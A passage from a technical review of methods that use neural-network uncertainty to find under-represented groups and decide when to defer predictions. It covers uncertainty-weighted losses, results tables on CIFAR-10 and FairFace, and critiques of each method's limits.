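where û is the predicted uncertainty and s is the share of training examples with a similar u. Common values of u therefore count for less. The exponent is γ = 1/(12 · variance of u), so the correction gets stronger as the values become more alike.

The correction can be very strong. Suppose u is 0.02 for 95% of the examples and 0.9 for the other 5%. The variance is 0.037, γ is about 2.3, and each rare example gets nearly 800 times the weight of a common one. If the second network can't distinguish the two kinds, its best prediction for every example is 0.06 without the correction and 0.88 with it. A deferral threshold of 0.5 would then defer every example instead of none, although the network has learned nothing about which predictions are wrong.

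The results suggest that something like this happened on some data sets. Li and colleagues measured balanced accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, which depends on how high the uncertainty is, and AUC, which depends only on how the examples rank by uncertainty.

| Photographs | Balanced accuracy, uncorrected | Balanced accuracy, corrected | AUC, uncorrected | AUC, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 65.2% | 81.1% | 88.0% | 88.4% |
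| House numbers | 83.9% | 88.0% | 93.4% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.9% | 78.8% | 85.6% | 89.1% |

For clothing, almost all of the gain came from a higher level of uncertainty, and a better threshold might have produced a similar gain. The ranking did improve on CIFAR-10, but its AUC of 89.1% only matched that of Monte Carlo dropout.

This method does nothing specific for small groups. In the earlier hospital example, the model made 90 errors in group A and 30 in group B, so giving errors more weight would mainly teach the second network what A's errors look like. If B's errors look different, the network could still miss them.

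### Using uncertainty to find under-represented cases

Group labels are often missing, and people may not know which groups to look for. Stone, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Uncertainty-Weighted Loss for Visual Bias Mitigation*, let the network's own uncertainty choose which examples to emphasise. They multiply each example's loss by

(1 + σ)^κ

where σ measures how much the probability of the correct label varies between posterior samples, and κ sets the strength. They draw the samples with a version of Markov chain Monte Carlo that works on small batches of data, and update σ after each of several training cycles.

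A test of the idea used a version of CIFAR-10 in which colour was misleading. In half of the classes 95% of the images were grey, and in the other half 95% were in colour. Images that broke this pattern made up 5% of the data, but 20% of the most uncertain tenth and less than 2% of the least uncertain tenth. High uncertainty was therefore a real but imprecise sign of rarity, since most images in the most uncertain tenth still followed the pattern, and 60% of those that broke it were outside that tenth.

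Weighting raised accuracy on this data set from 88.5% for an ordinary network to 89.2%, and cut a measure of reliance on colour from 0.074 to 0.035. A Bayesian network without the weights had an accuracy of 88.1% and a colour reliance of 0.060, so most of the improvement came from the weights. The best method that used labels showing which images were grey reached 92.9% and 0.004, so ignoring group labels when they are available gives substantially worse results.

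The approach is circular, because it can help only rare cases that already have high uncertainty. In the drug example, a model with separate response rates for the two groups gives a standard deviation of 0.013 for group A and 0.045 for group B. If κ is 10, each person in B then counts about 1.4 times as much as each person in A. A model with a single response rate gives a standard deviation of 0.014 for everyone, so B gets no extra weight, even though the model is wrong about 70% of its members.

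Results from earlier sections show that this can happen in practice. An ensemble became more certain about the RNA-binding protein QKI as QKI's share of the data fell, so these weights would have shrunk too. On COMPAS, they would have favoured men, the larger group. Boundary suppression also affects σ, so each person in the earlier group with 1 sick patient in 100 would get about the same weight as each person in the group with 180 in 900.

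Noisy labels cause the opposite error. An ambiguous or mislabelled photograph might have a σ of 0.2, and with κ at 10 it would count more than five times as much as a typical member of group A. Stone's later thesis, *Visual bias mitigation driven by Bayesian uncertainties* (2024), says that the example weights do not separate epistemic uncertainty from noise that varies between inputs, and treats both as useful. This is reasonable if noise is mostly a sign of difficult photographs from neglected groups, but if it comes from careless labelling, the weighting will lead the network to learn the mistakes. Stone and colleagues found that performance fell when they set κ too high, which they attribute to overfitting the examples with extra weight.

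Two related methods use the same signal. *Class Uncertainty* (2023) rebalances classes by the average uncertainty of their training examples instead of by their size. Averaging reduces the effect of a few bad labels, but a class with many would still get too much weight. The method also can't target a small group whose members are spread across all the classes. *Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses evidential uncertainty to find where a trained model relies on misleading features and then corrects the model, again without group labels. If the model is confidently wrong about a group, its uncertainty may be too low for this method to detect the problem.

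Giving examples extra weight because the network is uncertain about them also reduces that uncertainty. A network that has improved on rare cases this way could therefore be too certain about them when it is used for deferral. *Implicit Visual Bias Mitigation by Posterior Estimate Sharpening* (2023) uses the link between uncertainty and rarity after training, by adjusting the network's approximate posterior. It notes that no single method for reducing bias has worked on every visual benchmark.

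Collecting new data avoids the problem of false certainty. Stone's thesis describes experiments by Branchaud-Charron and colleagues in which a network selected new examples for labelling by how much its posterior samples disagreed about them. Accuracy for the rare groups rose and their epistemic uncertainty fell. The fall was justified because the network had new information. The selection is still circular, since it depends on the network's own uncertainty, but a person labels each example, and a case with no clear answer wastes one label instead of dominating the training loss.

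### Accuracy, uncertainty and deferral in the experiments

The studies measured different things, and only some of them are relevant to deferral.

| Method | Information needed beyond ordinary labels | Tested on demographic groups | Quality of uncertainty | Deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-aware prior | Group labels for a small data set | Sex combined with hair colour, accuracy only | Not measured | Not tested |
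| Long-tailed Bayesian decision and its successor | Class sizes, class shares in future cases, utilities | No | Measured overall and for common to rare classes | Not tested |
| Post-hoc loss calibration | Costs and unlabelled cases | No | Measured through costs and likelihood | Tested with equal classes |
| Class-balanced evidential learning | Class sizes | No | Measured overall | Described but not tested |
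| Balanced true class probability | None | No | Measured overall | Not tested |
| Epistemic weighting | None | Race and age, accuracy only | Share of rare cases at each level of uncertainty | Not tested |

The heartbeat results showed that accuracy on rare classes can improve while uncertainty estimates get worse. Li and Zhang found that uncertainty estimates can also get worse while accuracy stays about the same. When they removed the repulsive force that keeps the networks in their ensemble different from one another, accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed at about 50%, but the AUC for using uncertainty to distinguish correct from incorrect predictions fell from 81% to 76%.

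The test of epistemic weighting on faces comes closest to the situation of an under-represented group. Stone and colleagues trained a Bayesian network to tell faces from other objects, using 20,000 photographs of celebrities and 20,000 of other things. They tested it on FairFace, a collection of 108,501 photographs labelled with seven racial groups and nine age groups, and report that the gap in the share of faces detected narrowed for every subgroup. However, they compared the Bayesian network, which trained for 120 passes through the data, with an ordinary network that trained for 30. A comparison with an unweighted Bayesian network would have shown how much of the improvement came from weighting. Detecting a face is also much easier than making a diagnosis or predicting someone's future.

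Neither this test nor the one on blond men in CelebA measured whether the network's uncertainty identified its mistakes within each group. Researchers could measure this with existing methods and data. On FairFace, for example, they could defer the most uncertain photographs, then compare the share of faces missed in each group among the remaining photographs. Li and Zhang also suggest that their utilities could give more weight to particular demographic groups, but leave this to future work.
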